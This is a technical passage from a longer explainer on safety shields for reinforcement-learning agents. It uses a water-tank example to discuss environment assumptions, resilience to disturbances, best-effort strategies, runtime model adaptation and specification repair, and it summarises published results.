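Algorithms can check whether an assumption is sufficient, implementable and permissive, because these properties depend only on the game. Conner and colleagues contrast the automatic checks in their robot software with work on whether a specification matches what its author intended. That work relied on the specification and simulated scenarios. A specification could pass all of these checks and still contain a false assumption about the world.

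To test an assumption against the world, somebody needs observations, and some of the tank's assumptions are easier to test than others:

| Assumption for D = 3 | Permitted pairs | Excludes safe runs? | What could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draw takes the level outside 1 to 9 | 18 of 18 | No | Evidence that the tank never fails |
| No draw of 3 at level 1 with the inlet open | 13 of 18 | No | Draws recorded at level 1 |
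| Never draws 3 | 14 of 18 | Yes | A record of draws, or a flow restrictor |
| At most 1 after a draw of 3 | 26 of 36 | Yes | A record of consecutive draws |

The first assumption is useless for building a shield, since anyone who could confirm it would already know that the tank is safe. The second is hard to test because a cautious agent rarely lets the level fall to 1. Months of normal operation might produce no relevant observation, and the assumption would first be tested when the tank was nearly empty.

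The last two assumptions concern only the draws, so a meter on the outlet can collect evidence at every level, even before anyone installs the shield. A single logged bath at the wrong time would refute them, but no log can prove them, because the household may still do something it has not done in a year. No finite log could even refute the assumption that the household infinitely often draws at most 1 litre.

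The search for an assumption can also start from recorded behaviour. *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis* (Li, Dworkin and Seshia, 2011) mines assumptions from a counterstrategy, which describes an imagined opponent. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) addresses learning specifications from recorded runs. Recorded runs could help to choose between the two rules about baths, which the counterstrategy search cannot do. A shield can also revise its assumptions based on what it observes during operation, as a later section explains.

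If the environment is also being designed, nobody has to find out whether the assumption is true. Anand and colleagues developed their method for this case, in which two components are each other's environment and the assumption made for one becomes a requirement on the other. Permissiveness is valuable here because an assumption that excludes workable runs may conflict with the other component's goals. In one of their examples, two assumptions are both sufficient and implementable, but only one lets the other component reach its goal.

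The same option exists for part of the tank's environment, because an engineer can fit a restrictor that lets at most 2 litres per step through the outlet. The assumption "never draws 3" then holds whatever the household wants, although it excludes more of the household's moves than either of the first two assumptions in the table. The bath takes longer to fill, and the guarantee depends on the restrictor working.

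## What can a shield do when no strategy is sure to win?

An agent may have no winning strategy from the start, as in the ten-litre tank with D = 3, where the winning region is empty. It may also lose its winning strategy when the environment breaks an assumption. The bath example assumes that the household never draws more than 1 litre right after drawing 3. Suppose the household has just drawn 3 litres, the level is 1, and the agent opens the inlet. The household then draws 2 litres, which breaks the assumption. The level is still 1, but the household may now run another bath, which would empty the tank even with the inlet open. This state, with the level at 1 and a bath allowed, is the only one of the model's 18 states outside the winning region.

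When no strategy is sure to win, the solution of a safety game doesn't distinguish sensible actions from reckless ones. A shield that applies the usual test blocks every action, because none keeps every possible outcome inside the winning region. A shield with a paradise state permits every action once the assumption has failed. At level 1 with D = 3, for example, opening the inlet survives any draw except 3, while closing it survives only a draw of 0. Both actions count as losing in the game because the household can defeat either one.

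The deletion procedure records how soon the environment can force a violation, and an agent could choose the action that delays it longest. At level 5 with D = 3, the agent would open the inlet, because the level then falls to 4 at worst, whereas it can fall to 2 if the inlet is closed. But at level 1 the household can empty the tank in the next step whichever action the agent takes, so the delay is the same.

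### Counting the disturbances a state survives

Dallal, Neider and Tabuada (2016), in *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances*, extended the safety game with disturbances, which are rare events that override the intended result of the agent's move. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, explain why the usual treatments fail here. An opponent that controlled the disturbances would cause them at will. A model of when they occur is hard to get right for rare events and makes the game much larger. In the extended game, a disturbance can happen at any time, and the analysis only counts how many it takes to defeat the agent.

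A state has resilience k if the agent can win from it despite k − 1 disturbances but not despite k. States outside the winning region have resilience 0.

In the tank designed for D = 2, a draw of 3 can be treated as a disturbance. If the agent keeps the inlet open from level 3, each draw of 3 lowers the level by 1, and the third empties the tank. The draws that the model allows cannot lower the level while the inlet is open, so level 3 has resilience 3. The D = 2 shield also permits closing the inlet at level 3, but then a single draw of 3 empties the tank.

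Resilience equals the level up to level 6 and stays at 6 from there to level 9. It stops rising because the agent has to close the inlet at level 8 to rule out an overflow, and a draw of 3 then lowers the level to 5. Starting at level 7 or 9 does not help, because the household can bring the level to 8 with an ordinary draw of 1.

To compute resilience, Neider and colleagues give 0 to every state outside the winning region and then alternate between two updates. One gives k + 1 to states where a disturbance can lead to a state of resilience k. The other gives k to states where the agent cannot win while avoiding states with resilience k or less. A state keeps the first value it receives, and a game with n states needs at most 2n updates. For many kinds of game, this takes only a polynomial factor longer than solving the game without disturbances.

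A shield can use these numbers to keep some resilience in reserve. The table shows what a shield for the D = 2 tank can permit if the tank must also survive a given number of draws of 3. After each such draw, the shield uses the row above.

| Draws of 3 to survive | Winning levels | Opening permitted at | Closing permitted at | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 7 | 3 to 9 | 14 of 18 |
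| 1 | 2 to 9 | 2 to 7 | 4 to 9 | 12 of 18 |
| 2 | 3 to 9 | 3 to 7 | 5 to 9 | 10 of 18 |
| 3 | 4 to 9 | 4 to 7 | 6 to 9 | 8 of 18 |
| 4 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 7 | 7 to 9 | 6 of 18 |
| 5 | 6 to 9 | 6 to 7 | 8 to 9 | 4 of 18 |
| 6 | none | none | none | 0 of 18 |

Each extra draw removes one starting level and two level-action pairs, until none are left at the sixth. An engineer who was sure that the household draws 3 at most twice could get the same shield by making that an environment assumption. Resilience does not require fixing the number of draws in advance, since the agent can take the most resilient action at each level, opening the inlet at 7 or below and closing it at 8 or above. But a shield that allowed only these actions would leave the learner no choice.

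The guarantee covers only the disturbances the modeller has listed. The count above ignores draws of 4 litres, although one of them does as much damage as two draws of 3 litres when the inlet is open. But the count is also pessimistic, because it is based on the household making the worst draws the model allows between disturbances. If the household draws at most 1 litre for five steps in a row, the agent can raise the level from 1 to at least 6 and restore full resilience.

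Ehlers and Topcu (2014), in *Resilience to intermittent assumption violations in reactive synthesis*, defined a related notion, k-resilience, for GR(1) specifications. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) computes a different kind of margin, the size of the perturbation a controller can tolerate, from sets the fixed-point algorithm already produces. The D = 2 tank has no such margin if a larger draw can recur at every step, because the inlet only just matches the largest assumed draw. Yet from level 6 it survives five isolated draws of 3.

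With D = 3, every level has resilience 0, so resilience cannot be used to rank them. Neider and colleagues ask whether a lucky disturbance could rescue an agent that is already losing, but leave the question for later work.

### Recovering after a failure

Resilience counts disturbances up to the first violation. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesizing robust systems*, consider what the system should do after that. If the environment breaks a safety assumption for a while, they require the system to return to normal operation with as few errors as possible. If it breaks a liveness assumption, they require the system to fulfil as many guarantees as it can.

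*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier tool that makes the first requirement precise. The tool synthesises controllers for which finitely many violations of the safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees.

The D = 2 tank cannot meet this standard, even if a dry tank may refill. Enough draws of 3 bring the level to 0. If the household then draws 2 litres at every step, which the assumption allows, the open inlet never raises the level, so the tank stays dry. A tank designed for D = 1 recovers in one step, because an open inlet then adds at least 1 litre more than the household draws. Both tanks have the same inlet and capacity, and an ordinary shield exists for each.

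*Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events* (Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, 2014) builds recovery transitions into a robot's controller so that, where possible, the robot can still make progress towards its goals after an assumption fails. The method also revises the assumptions at run time, as the next section describes.

All these approaches suit systems that can tolerate a violation, such as a household water supply that fails for a minute, but they are of little use once a drone has flown into a building.

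### Best-effort strategies

Synthesis tools normally return nothing when no winning strategy exists, although the real environment may be far from hostile. In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021) instead look for a strategy that never needlessly reduces the agent's chances of winning.

One way to compare strategies is by the environments each can handle. Strategy σ₁ dominates strategy σ₂ if, among the environment strategies that satisfy the assumption, σ₁ reaches the goal against every one that σ₂ does. It strictly dominates σ₂ if it also reaches the goal against at least one where σ₂ fails. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

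An equivalent test applies to each history separately, where a history is everything that has happened so far. A history is winning if the agent can still enforce the goal, losing if no continuation reaches it, and pending otherwise. A strategy is best-effort exactly when it meets two conditions for the histories that can arise under it. After every winning history, it must guarantee the goal, and after every pending history, it must reach the goal against at least one environment strategy.

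In a safety game, this comes down to the winning region W and the set C from the previous section, where the system can still stay safe if both players cooperate:

- In W, the agent takes a permitted action.
- In C but outside W, it takes any action after which some environment move leads to a state in C.
- Outside C, it may do anything, because a violation is certain.

A best-effort strategy always exists. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) proves this by starting with any strategy and repairing it one history at a time. If the strategy does worse after some history than it could, the proof replaces its behavior from there on with a strategy that attains the best value. There may be infinitely many such histories, but each repair changes only what happens after its own history, so the repaired strategies approach a limit, and this limit is best-effort.

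If the agent has a winning strategy, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so requiring best effort loses no guarantee. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out that a best-effort strategy is still useful when the agent has no winning strategy, because it enforces the goal as soon as the environment's moves make that possible.

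Best-effort synthesis is also in the same doubly exponential complexity class as ordinary synthesis. Aminof and colleagues prove that it is 2EXPTIME-complete for goals and assumptions in linear temporal logic, whereas earlier work had implied only a quadruply exponential bound. Their algorithm finds a winning strategy for the states that have one and a cooperative strategy for the rest, then joins the two.

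### What best effort allows at level 1

At level 1 with D = 3, a best-effort agent may either open or close the inlet, even though opening is safe for three of the four possible draws and closing for only one. The definition accepts both actions because neither dominates the other. For example, a household might never draw anything if the agent begins by closing the inlet, but draw 3 at every step if the agent begins by opening it. With this household, an agent that keeps the inlet closed stays safe, and any agent that opens it first fails. Another household could do the reverse.

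Hiding the inlet from the household for the current step would not change this. The household could draw nothing in the first step, see what the agent did, and punish it from the second step on.

Every strategy for the D = 3 tank is best-effort, because every position belongs to C and so no action turns a pending history into a losing one. The agent may open the inlet at level 9 and rely on the household to draw at least 2 litres. A shield that permitted all best-effort behaviour would permit all 18 level-action pairs.

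Best effort rules out more in the bath example, where the agent has left a large winning region. If the agent opens the inlet at level 1 and the household draws 0 or 1, the agent returns to the winning region and must then take only permitted actions. But best effort also allows it to keep the inlet closed at level 1 forever, because the household might never draw water again. The level then never rises, so the agent never returns to the winning region.

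How an assumption enters the definition also matters. Aminof and colleagues give the example of the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO, who has to load boxes at a spaceport. Under the assumption, the port will dismantle him if he stops loading while boxes are waiting, or if the ship has to leave before he has finished. He will be rescued two steps after he sees Luke Skywalker. He cannot be sure to survive, but a best-effort strategy under this assumption keeps him loading.

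Suppose a designer moves the assumption into the goal and asks for best effort on "if A, then G". Loading nothing in the first step becomes acceptable, because some imaginary port breaks the rules, spares an idle droid and dismantles a busy one, even though an idle droid is certain to lose in every port that keeps the rules. The two ways of using an assumption lead to equivalent synthesis problems for winning strategies, but not for best-effort strategies.

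### Comparing actions on the same draws

A real household does not punish an agent for opening the inlet. Damm and Finkbeiner, in *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?*, rule out such reactions by comparing strategies on the same fixed sequence of disturbances, meaning inputs the agent does not control. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well on every sequence. They call this remorsefree dominance, because an agent using the dominant strategy never learns afterwards that the other would have been better.

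With fixed draws, opening the inlet at level 1 beats closing it. Take any strategy that starts by closing. A second strategy can open the inlet in the first step, which puts it 2 litres ahead, and then keep it closed through the step in which the original first opens it. The levels are then equal, and the second strategy copies the original from there. Its level never exceeds 3 before that point, so it cannot overflow, and it survives every sequence of draws that the original survives. It can also survive a household that always draws 1 litre, which empties the original's tank at once.

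This order does not settle every choice. At level 8, opening the inlet causes an overflow if the household draws nothing. But if the household draws 3 litres six times in a row and 1 litre per step after that, an agent that opens the inlet now can get through with 2 litres left, while one that closes it now runs dry on the sixth draw. The better action depends on future draws, so no strategy from level 8 does at least as well as every other on all sequences. *What You Really Need To Know About Your Neighbor* (2016) states informally that, in general, a dominant strategy exists if whether the specification can be satisfied does not depend on future inputs or on variables the agent cannot see.

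A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy beats, and there can be many. A dominant strategy must match or beat every other strategy, so one may not exist. *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies* draws the same distinction for environment strategies that react to the agent. A best-effort strategy succeeds against a maximal set of them, while a dominant strategy succeeds against the maximum set.

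A model may also lack a dominant strategy because it is too coarse. In Damm and Finkbeiner's example, a car should avoid braking, but safety takes priority. A tyre may fail at any time, so no strategy can guarantee safety. In a model without lanes, a car that ignores a warning may hit the obstacle or may pass it in the other lane, so braking on a warning is sometimes better than never braking and sometimes worse. In a refined model with lanes, the car gets a warning only when the obstacle is in its lane. Braking exactly when warned is then dominant, although a burst tyre can still make it fail.

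This approach does not guarantee that the agent will win, only that no other strategy would have done better in the situation that arose.

### Levels of cooperation

Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, grade strategies by how well they serve both the guarantee G and the assumption A. They want a system that is correct, pursues G even after A has failed, still tries to achieve G when it cannot guarantee it in the worst case, and helps the environment satisfy A. A strategy can enforce an objective, so that it holds on every run, or keep it possible, so that after every finite play some continuation still satisfies it. Combining these requirements gives 128 candidate levels, which reduce to 14 once equivalent levels are merged.

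One example is a contract between an IT provider and a customer. Under G, whenever the computer breaks, the provider must eventually deliver a new one, or a technician must repair it and bring free printing supplies. Under A, every roadblock eventually clears, and a technician who can reach the customer eventually succeeds. The provider can also block the road.

| Provider's behaviour | Does G hold? | Can A still hold? |
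|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road and sends nothing | No | No |
| Blocks the road but sends supplies | Only if the computer recovers by itself | No |
| Leaves the road open, sends a technician with supplies | Whenever A holds | Yes |
| Blocks the road, keeps delivering new computers | Always | No |
| Leaves the road open, keeps delivering new computers | Always | Yes |

All five behaviours satisfy "if A, then G", so an ordinary synthesis tool could return any of them. The hierarchy ranks the last behaviour above the others, but it does not rank the technician against the computers delivered over a blocked road, because one favours A and the other favours G.

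The synthesised system also moves up a level during operation when the environment's behaviour allows it. Suppose the system can do its job only by requesting, once, a series of environment actions that might fail. At first, it cannot guarantee that the environment will remain able to satisfy the assumption. After the actions succeed, it can guarantee this by never requesting them again. The worst-case running time is again doubly exponential.

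This hierarchy is less helpful than it looks for a shield that enforces only a safety rule. Keeping such a rule possible after every finite play means never breaking it, since no continuation can repair a violation. So "keep G possible" is as demanding as "enforce G", and no strategy achieves either for the tank with D = 3. A strategy could meet a weaker requirement, that at least one run from the start satisfies G. The main hierarchy omits this requirement because the system could behave arbitrarily once the environment departed from that run.

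The levels are useful when the specification also has a goal. If the D = 2 tank must also keep returning to level 7 or more, without the assumption about small draws, an ordinary tool reports failure. But the agent's earlier strategy, opening the inlet at 7 or below and closing it otherwise, still enforces the safety part, and the household can always let the level rise. The agent keeps its safety guarantee and loses only the certainty of reaching the goal.

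### Opponents with goals of their own

When the environment consists of other agents, a designer may know their objectives. In *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) give every player an objective and call a strategy admissible if no other strategy strictly dominates it. They assume that nobody uses a dominated strategy, since some other strategy does at least as well against everything the other players might do and better in some cases. Each player then needs an admissible strategy that wins against all admissible strategies of the others.

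In their example, a device driver asks a scheduler to run two tasks. The scheduler must run task 1 on its first or second turn after the request and task 2 on exactly the second, but never both at once. The driver must request each task infinitely often, without repeating a request before the scheduler has run the task. Neither can win against a hostile opponent. The driver can overload the scheduler by requesting both tasks all the time, and the scheduler can keep the driver from meeting its goal by never running anything.

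But a driver that repeats its requests too early is certain to miss its own objective, while one that waits might achieve it. Requesting constantly is therefore a dominated strategy, and the scheduler may ignore that possibility. The scheduler then wins by running task 1 when both requests arrive together and task 2 a turn later.

Other rules for players with separate goals also allow a solution in which the driver and scheduler follow one exact sequence of requests and grants, and sabotage each other if either deviates. Such a solution makes little sense for components written by different people. Under the assume-admissible rule, each player can independently choose any of its suitable strategies, and every combination satisfies all the objectives. Deciding whether such strategies exist takes polynomial time if each objective requires something to happen infinitely often, and is PSPACE-complete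 for a more general class of objectives.

The guarantee fails if another player makes a mistake or has a different goal from the one assumed. Suppose the designer of the D = 3 tank assumes that the household also wants to keep the level in the range 1 to 9. The household can always ensure this, so its admissible strategies are those that never let the tank fail. Any behaviour by the agent then counts as winning, even closing the inlet at level 1. Safety depends entirely on the household, as it did under the ten-move assumption in the previous section.

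Assuming rational behaviour also does not restrict the rest of the environment, such as wind, water pressure or rounding error. If one of these is modelled as a player with no objective, it has no dominated strategies, so the agent has to prepare for every move that player could make, as in the ordinary safety game.

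## Can a shield correct its model of the environment while it runs?

Engineers usually compute a shield before the system starts, from a model that then stays fixed. If the household later draws more water than the model allows, a shield that monitors the draws can detect this and switch to another model. A shield might also become less restrictive after a long period without large draws, but that is much harder to justify.

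### Noticing a broken assumption

After each step, a monitor checks whether the new state belongs to T(s, a), the set of next states that the model allows. In the ten-litre tank, if the agent closes the inlet at level 5 and the level falls to 3, the household must have drawn 2 litres, which contradicts the model with D = 1. A shield with a paradise state already contains such a monitor, because the shield enters that state at the first move the model forbids.

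No finite record can disprove an assumption about what will eventually happen, so Georgescu's monitor issues only a warning when the environment has gone many steps without fulfilling one.

The monitor can detect the failure of even a safety assumption too late to prevent a violation. Of the actions that the D = 1 shield permits, only closing the inlet at level 2 can lead to a violation if the household draws 2 litres. If the household's first 2-litre draw happens then, it empties the tank, and the monitor detects the broken assumption in the same step as the violation. After any other permitted action, the level stays between 1 and 9, so the D = 2 shield can take over.

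A change of model therefore preserves safety only if the first forbidden move leaves the system inside the new model's winning region. A designer can ensure this in advance by blocking every action after which one forbidden move would take the system out of that region. In the tank, the shield would have to block the close action at level 2. This turns the D = 1 shield into the D = 2 shield, so the agent gains nothing from starting with the more optimistic model.

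A first draw of 3 litres is worse. It empties the tank if the agent has just opened the inlet at level 1 or closed it at level 2 or 3. In other cases the tank does not empty, but if the new model allows a draw of 3 litres at every step, its winning region is empty, and the shield has to fall back on the methods of the previous section.

### Ruling out candidate models

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a finite set of candidate models instead of one. Each candidate comes with a controller and a proof that the controller is safe if the candidate is correct. At every step, the algorithm does the following:

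1. It deletes each candidate that the last observed transition contradicts.
2. It finds the actions that are safe in all the remaining candidates.
3. It lets the learner choose one of these actions.

The system stays safe throughout if the initial set of models contains a correct one. The correct model never conflicts with an observation, so the algorithm never deletes it. Every action the learner takes is safe in all the remaining candidates, so it is safe in the correct one even if the learner does not know which one that is.

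The proof also requires every state the system reaches to have at least one action that is safe in all the remaining candidates. Suppose the household always draws 1 litre, but the engineer does not know whether the valve is wired correctly. At level 9, the command "open" causes an overflow under one candidate and "close" causes one under the other, so no action is safe in both. At levels 2 to 8, both commands are safe under both candidates, and the next change in the level reveals the wiring, so an agent that starts at level 5 can learn the wiring safely.

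Deleting candidates makes the shield less cautious only if the candidates' predictions conflict. Suppose the household draws the same amount at every step, and the three candidates are 0, 1 and 2 litres. Opening is safe under all three at levels 1 to 7, and closing is safe under all three at levels 3 to 9, which gives 14 permitted pairs of level and action. One step reveals the amount, and whichever it is, the number of permitted pairs rises to 16.

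Suppose the candidates are the ordinary models with D = 1 and D = 2. A draw of 2 litres deletes the first, but no sequence of smaller draws can delete the second, because it allows those too. In a household that never draws more than 1 litre, the shield therefore always permits the same 14 pairs as the D = 2 shield. Observation can refute a model only by showing a move that the model leaves out, so it cannot refute one whose only error is to include moves nobody makes.

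Fulton and Platzer's main experiment uses candidate models that conflict. One car follows another, and an unknown factor multiplies the acceleration the controller requests. The factor stays constant within an episode but may change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps, their learner never crashed. Justified speculative control, an earlier method that works from a single model, crashed 204 times and collected less reward. Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand for these tests, so the proofs do not cover the code that ran.

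A second version of the algorithm favours actions that would distinguish the candidates. It eventually deletes every wrong candidate with probability 1, provided that in every state, for each wrong candidate, some action is safe in all candidates and would show that candidate to be wrong. This condition is strong because two models of the tank may differ only in what happens at level 1, which a cautious agent rarely visits.

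Deleting candidates also assumes that the environment does not change. If the acceleration factor changed in the middle of an episode, the shield might already have deleted the candidate that is now correct. For changes the designer expects, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of candidates. Their example is a car that first crosses a junction and then meets a pedestrian. Restoring the set keeps the guarantee if every state in which the first task can end is a safe starting state for the second.

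### Narrowing a range of possibilities

A finite list of candidates is awkward when the unknown quantity can take any value in a range. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let the shield depend on bounds for that quantity and tighten them as measurements arrive.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point on a track of unknown slope. A train at speed v with a guaranteed braking rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second, that is 400 metres if b is 0.5 metres per second squared and 200 metres if b is 1. The shield starts by assuming the worst slope the engineer considers possible, and lets the train approach faster once it has a better bound on the slope.

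The engineer has to state how quickly the slope's effect on acceleration can change, say by at most k per metre. A measurement ω taken d metres back then limits the effect at the train's current position to ω + kd, plus an allowance for measurement noise. Averaging n measurements gives the upper bound

average of (ωᵢ + kdᵢ) + σz/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z is chosen so that the bound is wrong with probability at most ε. More measurements reduce the noise term, but older ones come from further away and so increase the average distance. In the experiments, a learned rule for combining measurements did about as well as the best fixed rule, both on irregular tracks with little noise and on smooth tracks with more.

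Each new bound uses up ε from a total safety budget. When the budget runs out, the shield stops tightening its bounds. The probability that the system ever becomes unsafe, including while the agent is still learning, is at most the total budget.

Two rules protect this guarantee. The learner may choose which measurements to combine, but it must do so without seeing their values, since it could otherwise keep only the most favourable ones. It also must not reuse a measurement in a later step, because the earlier result may have influenced where the train went next, and reuse would then indirectly let measured values affect the selection.

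Feng and colleagues compared learners with the adaptive shield, with the same shield but without updates to its bounds, and with no shield:

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed bounds | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, smoother slopes | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
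| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

No agent with either kind of shield crashed. The two shields differ mainly in how much caution they keep, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of caution, which the earlier experiments did not do. On the irregular tracks, fixed bounds lowered return by 4.2 points compared with no shield, and updating the bounds recovered 3.3 of those points. In the bridge task, the shield with fixed bounds never learns where the bridge is, so the robot cannot complete its task.

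The guarantee holds if the model is correct for some values of the unknown quantities and the noise has the stated distribution. If the slope changes faster than k allows, or the brakes wear out during the run, the bounds may be wrong far more often than budgeted.

### Learning the moves from experience

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts without a model of the environment. The method records the agent's runs as a tree, in which each branch is a sequence of moves and observations. It then merges points in the tree that seem to have the same future, and solves a safety game on the result. If an action failed at one point, merging lets the shield block a similar action at another point where the agent has never tried it.

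With little data, merging can err in either direction. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if a long enough sequence of observations supports the merge. They also assume that untried actions are safe, because otherwise the agent could not explore.

In the tank, such a shield would permit closing the inlet at level 2 until the household had drawn 2 litres at that level or in a situation that the method had merged with it. The shield guarantees safety only once the learned model covers everything the real system can do. Waga and colleagues argue that the model will do so in the limit, if the learner keeps exploring all available actions and its episodes are long enough.

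The experiments covered seven tasks, each run 30 times. In every task, the shield reduced the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour, but the size of the reduction varied widely. In a car-racing task, it was about 77% compared with an unshielded learner. In a small grid shared with a randomly moving robot, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, or about 20%.

The finished controllers also had mixed results. In a taxi task, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100%. In the grid task, it fell from 80% to 73%, and the average reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues think the shield wrongly classed some useful actions as similar to dangerous ones. A learned shield can therefore be too permissive about unseen moves and overcautious about harmless ones at the same time.

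Their method assumes that the agent's and environment's moves together determine the outcome. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, instead learn a probabilistic model and block actions that are too risky (see the next section). During training, they assume that an untried action leaves the state unchanged. For the final shield, they suggest the much more cautious assumption that it causes a violation, but this covers only actions the agent has never tried in a given state. If the agent has closed the inlet at level 2 ten times and seen only draws of 0 and 1, the model contains only those two outcomes.

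Tappler and colleagues tested their shields in 24 grid worlds with slippery cells and pits, repeating each experiment 30 times. Training ran for 30,000 episodes, and they rebuilt the shield after every 1,000. Among the maps where the direct route runs past pits, the shield made hardly any difference on the three smallest. On the fourth smallest, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. On the two largest, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently by the end of training.

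In another set of maps, where the pits were further from the best routes, the shield barely changed the return or the number of violations at any size. Even where shields helped, agents regularly fell into pits in the early episodes, because a learned shield of this kind needs some accidents, or at least near misses, before it can block unsafe actions.

### Tracking hidden changes

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots whose mass, friction and other physical properties vary between episodes and cannot be observed directly. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance, and adjusts the weights to fit recent observations.

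The learner proposes several actions, and the shield predicts where each one leads. It discards those that come too close to a hazard, allowing a safety margin based on recent prediction errors. If no action passes, the shield takes the one with the best safety score. Because it usually looks only one or two steps ahead, it can reach a state where no safe action is left. The winning region of a correct safety game contains no such states.

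Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε accounts for failures to find a safe action. The experiments aimed for δ = 2%, so even with ε = 0, the bound allows an average of 20 violations in 1,000 steps. The bound also requires the margin to cover the prediction error with probability 1 − δ after the environment changes, which past errors cannot guarantee.

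Kwon and colleagues tested two kinds of robot on four tasks each, adding obstacles and setting the physical properties outside the range used in training. They combined the shield with a training method that steers the learner away from risky actions. Across the tasks, this combination had one of the best balances between return and violations, even though the six competing algorithms received the true physical properties as input. The shield had to check the robot's actions on 7% to 29% of steps. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when conditions fall outside those covered by the training data.

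### Repairing the specification

Sometimes the new observation shows that no strategy can keep the original guarantee. Georgescu's method can then change the guarantee as well as the assumption. When the monitor detects a broken assumption, the system pauses the agent and takes these steps:

1. It weakens the assumption until it allows what has just happened.
2. It checks whether the agent can still meet the original guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield.
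3. If not, it computes a counterstrategy, uses it to weaken the guarantees, and repeats this until the agent can win.

After the repair, the agent can always continue, because the repaired specification has a winning strategy from the current state. But if the repair reached step 3, the agent can continue only because it now has less to achieve.

In one test, a mine pump must run after the water gets high and stay off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two rules contradict each other. The repair drops the assumption and applies the pumping rule only when there is no methane.

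The agents trained where the assumption held and then ran where it did not. They followed the rules in every test run with the adaptive shield, but in none with a fixed shield that allowed any action whenever the rules conflicted, for a similar reward (−765 against −747). A fixed controller computed from the repaired specification also followed the rules every time, but its reward was lower, at −1,018.

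These success rates are for the repaired rules, which allow the pump to stay off while the mine floods. No controller could have followed both of the original rules, so the repair had to give up one. The specification alone does not show that an explosion is worse than a flood, so somebody has to make that judgement, preferably before the system is running.

The second test uses the submarine game *Seaquest*. The submarine must never run out of oxygen and should eventually reach divers at several depths. In the test, oxygen runs out twice as fast once 48 of the 64 units remain. The repair allows for the faster rate, keeps the oxygen rule and drops the requirement to reach divers at two of the depths. Agents with the repaired shield never ran out of oxygen, while those with the original shield ran out in every test episode.

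The rate of oxygen use doubled while the submarine still had enough oxygen to surface from any depth. In the specification, the submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 takes 23 steps. This uses 46 units of oxygen at the doubled rate, and the submarine had 48 left. If the rate had doubled with only 30 units left, the submarine could already have been at maximum depth, which the original shield could have allowed because surfacing took only 23 units at the old rate. Surfacing would then have taken 46 units, and no repair could have saved the submarine.

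### What can 300 harmless draws show?

Relaxing the shield because the household has not yet drawn 3 litres requires a statistical argument.

Suppose each draw is independent of the others and comes from the same distribution, in which a draw of 3 has probability p. The probability of seeing no 3 in 300 draws is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

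(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 harmless draws, the probability p of a draw of 3 could still be almost 1% per step. If p is that high, the chance of at least one draw of 3 in the next 300 steps is 95%. After n harmless draws, the upper bound on p is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million draws. The bound never reaches zero, but the safety game requires a probability of zero for any move it leaves out.

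Feng and colleagues can draw stronger conclusions from limited data because they assume more. The engineer has stated how fast slopes can change, so a measured slope limits what the slope can be a metre further on. A household's small draws put no comparable limit on its largest one.

The 1% bound also fails if the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose the household draws 2 litres whenever the agent closes the inlet at level 2, and at most 1 litre otherwise. An appliance that refills when the water pressure drops might behave this way. Under the D = 2 shield, the agent never closes the inlet at level 2, so 300 steps pass without a draw of 2. The same formula gives a probability below 1% for such a draw. The shield then relaxes to D = 1, and the tank runs dry the first time the agent closes the inlet at level 2.

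In that state, the probability was 100% all along. Three million more steps under the D = 2 shield would have produced the same clean record, because the shield blocks the agent from closing the inlet at level 2, so the agent can't observe how the household would respond.

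## Do probabilities make a shield less conservative?

The safety game does not model how likely each environment move is. A Markov decision process replaces the opponent with chance, so after action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Every policy then has a definite probability of ever breaking the safety rule, and the designer can decide how high a probability to accept.

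If the designer accepts no risk, the probabilities do not make the shield less conservative. In a finite model, a shield that must keep the system safe forever with probability one permits the same actions as a shield computed for a game against a hostile environment.

### Why probability one brings the opponent back

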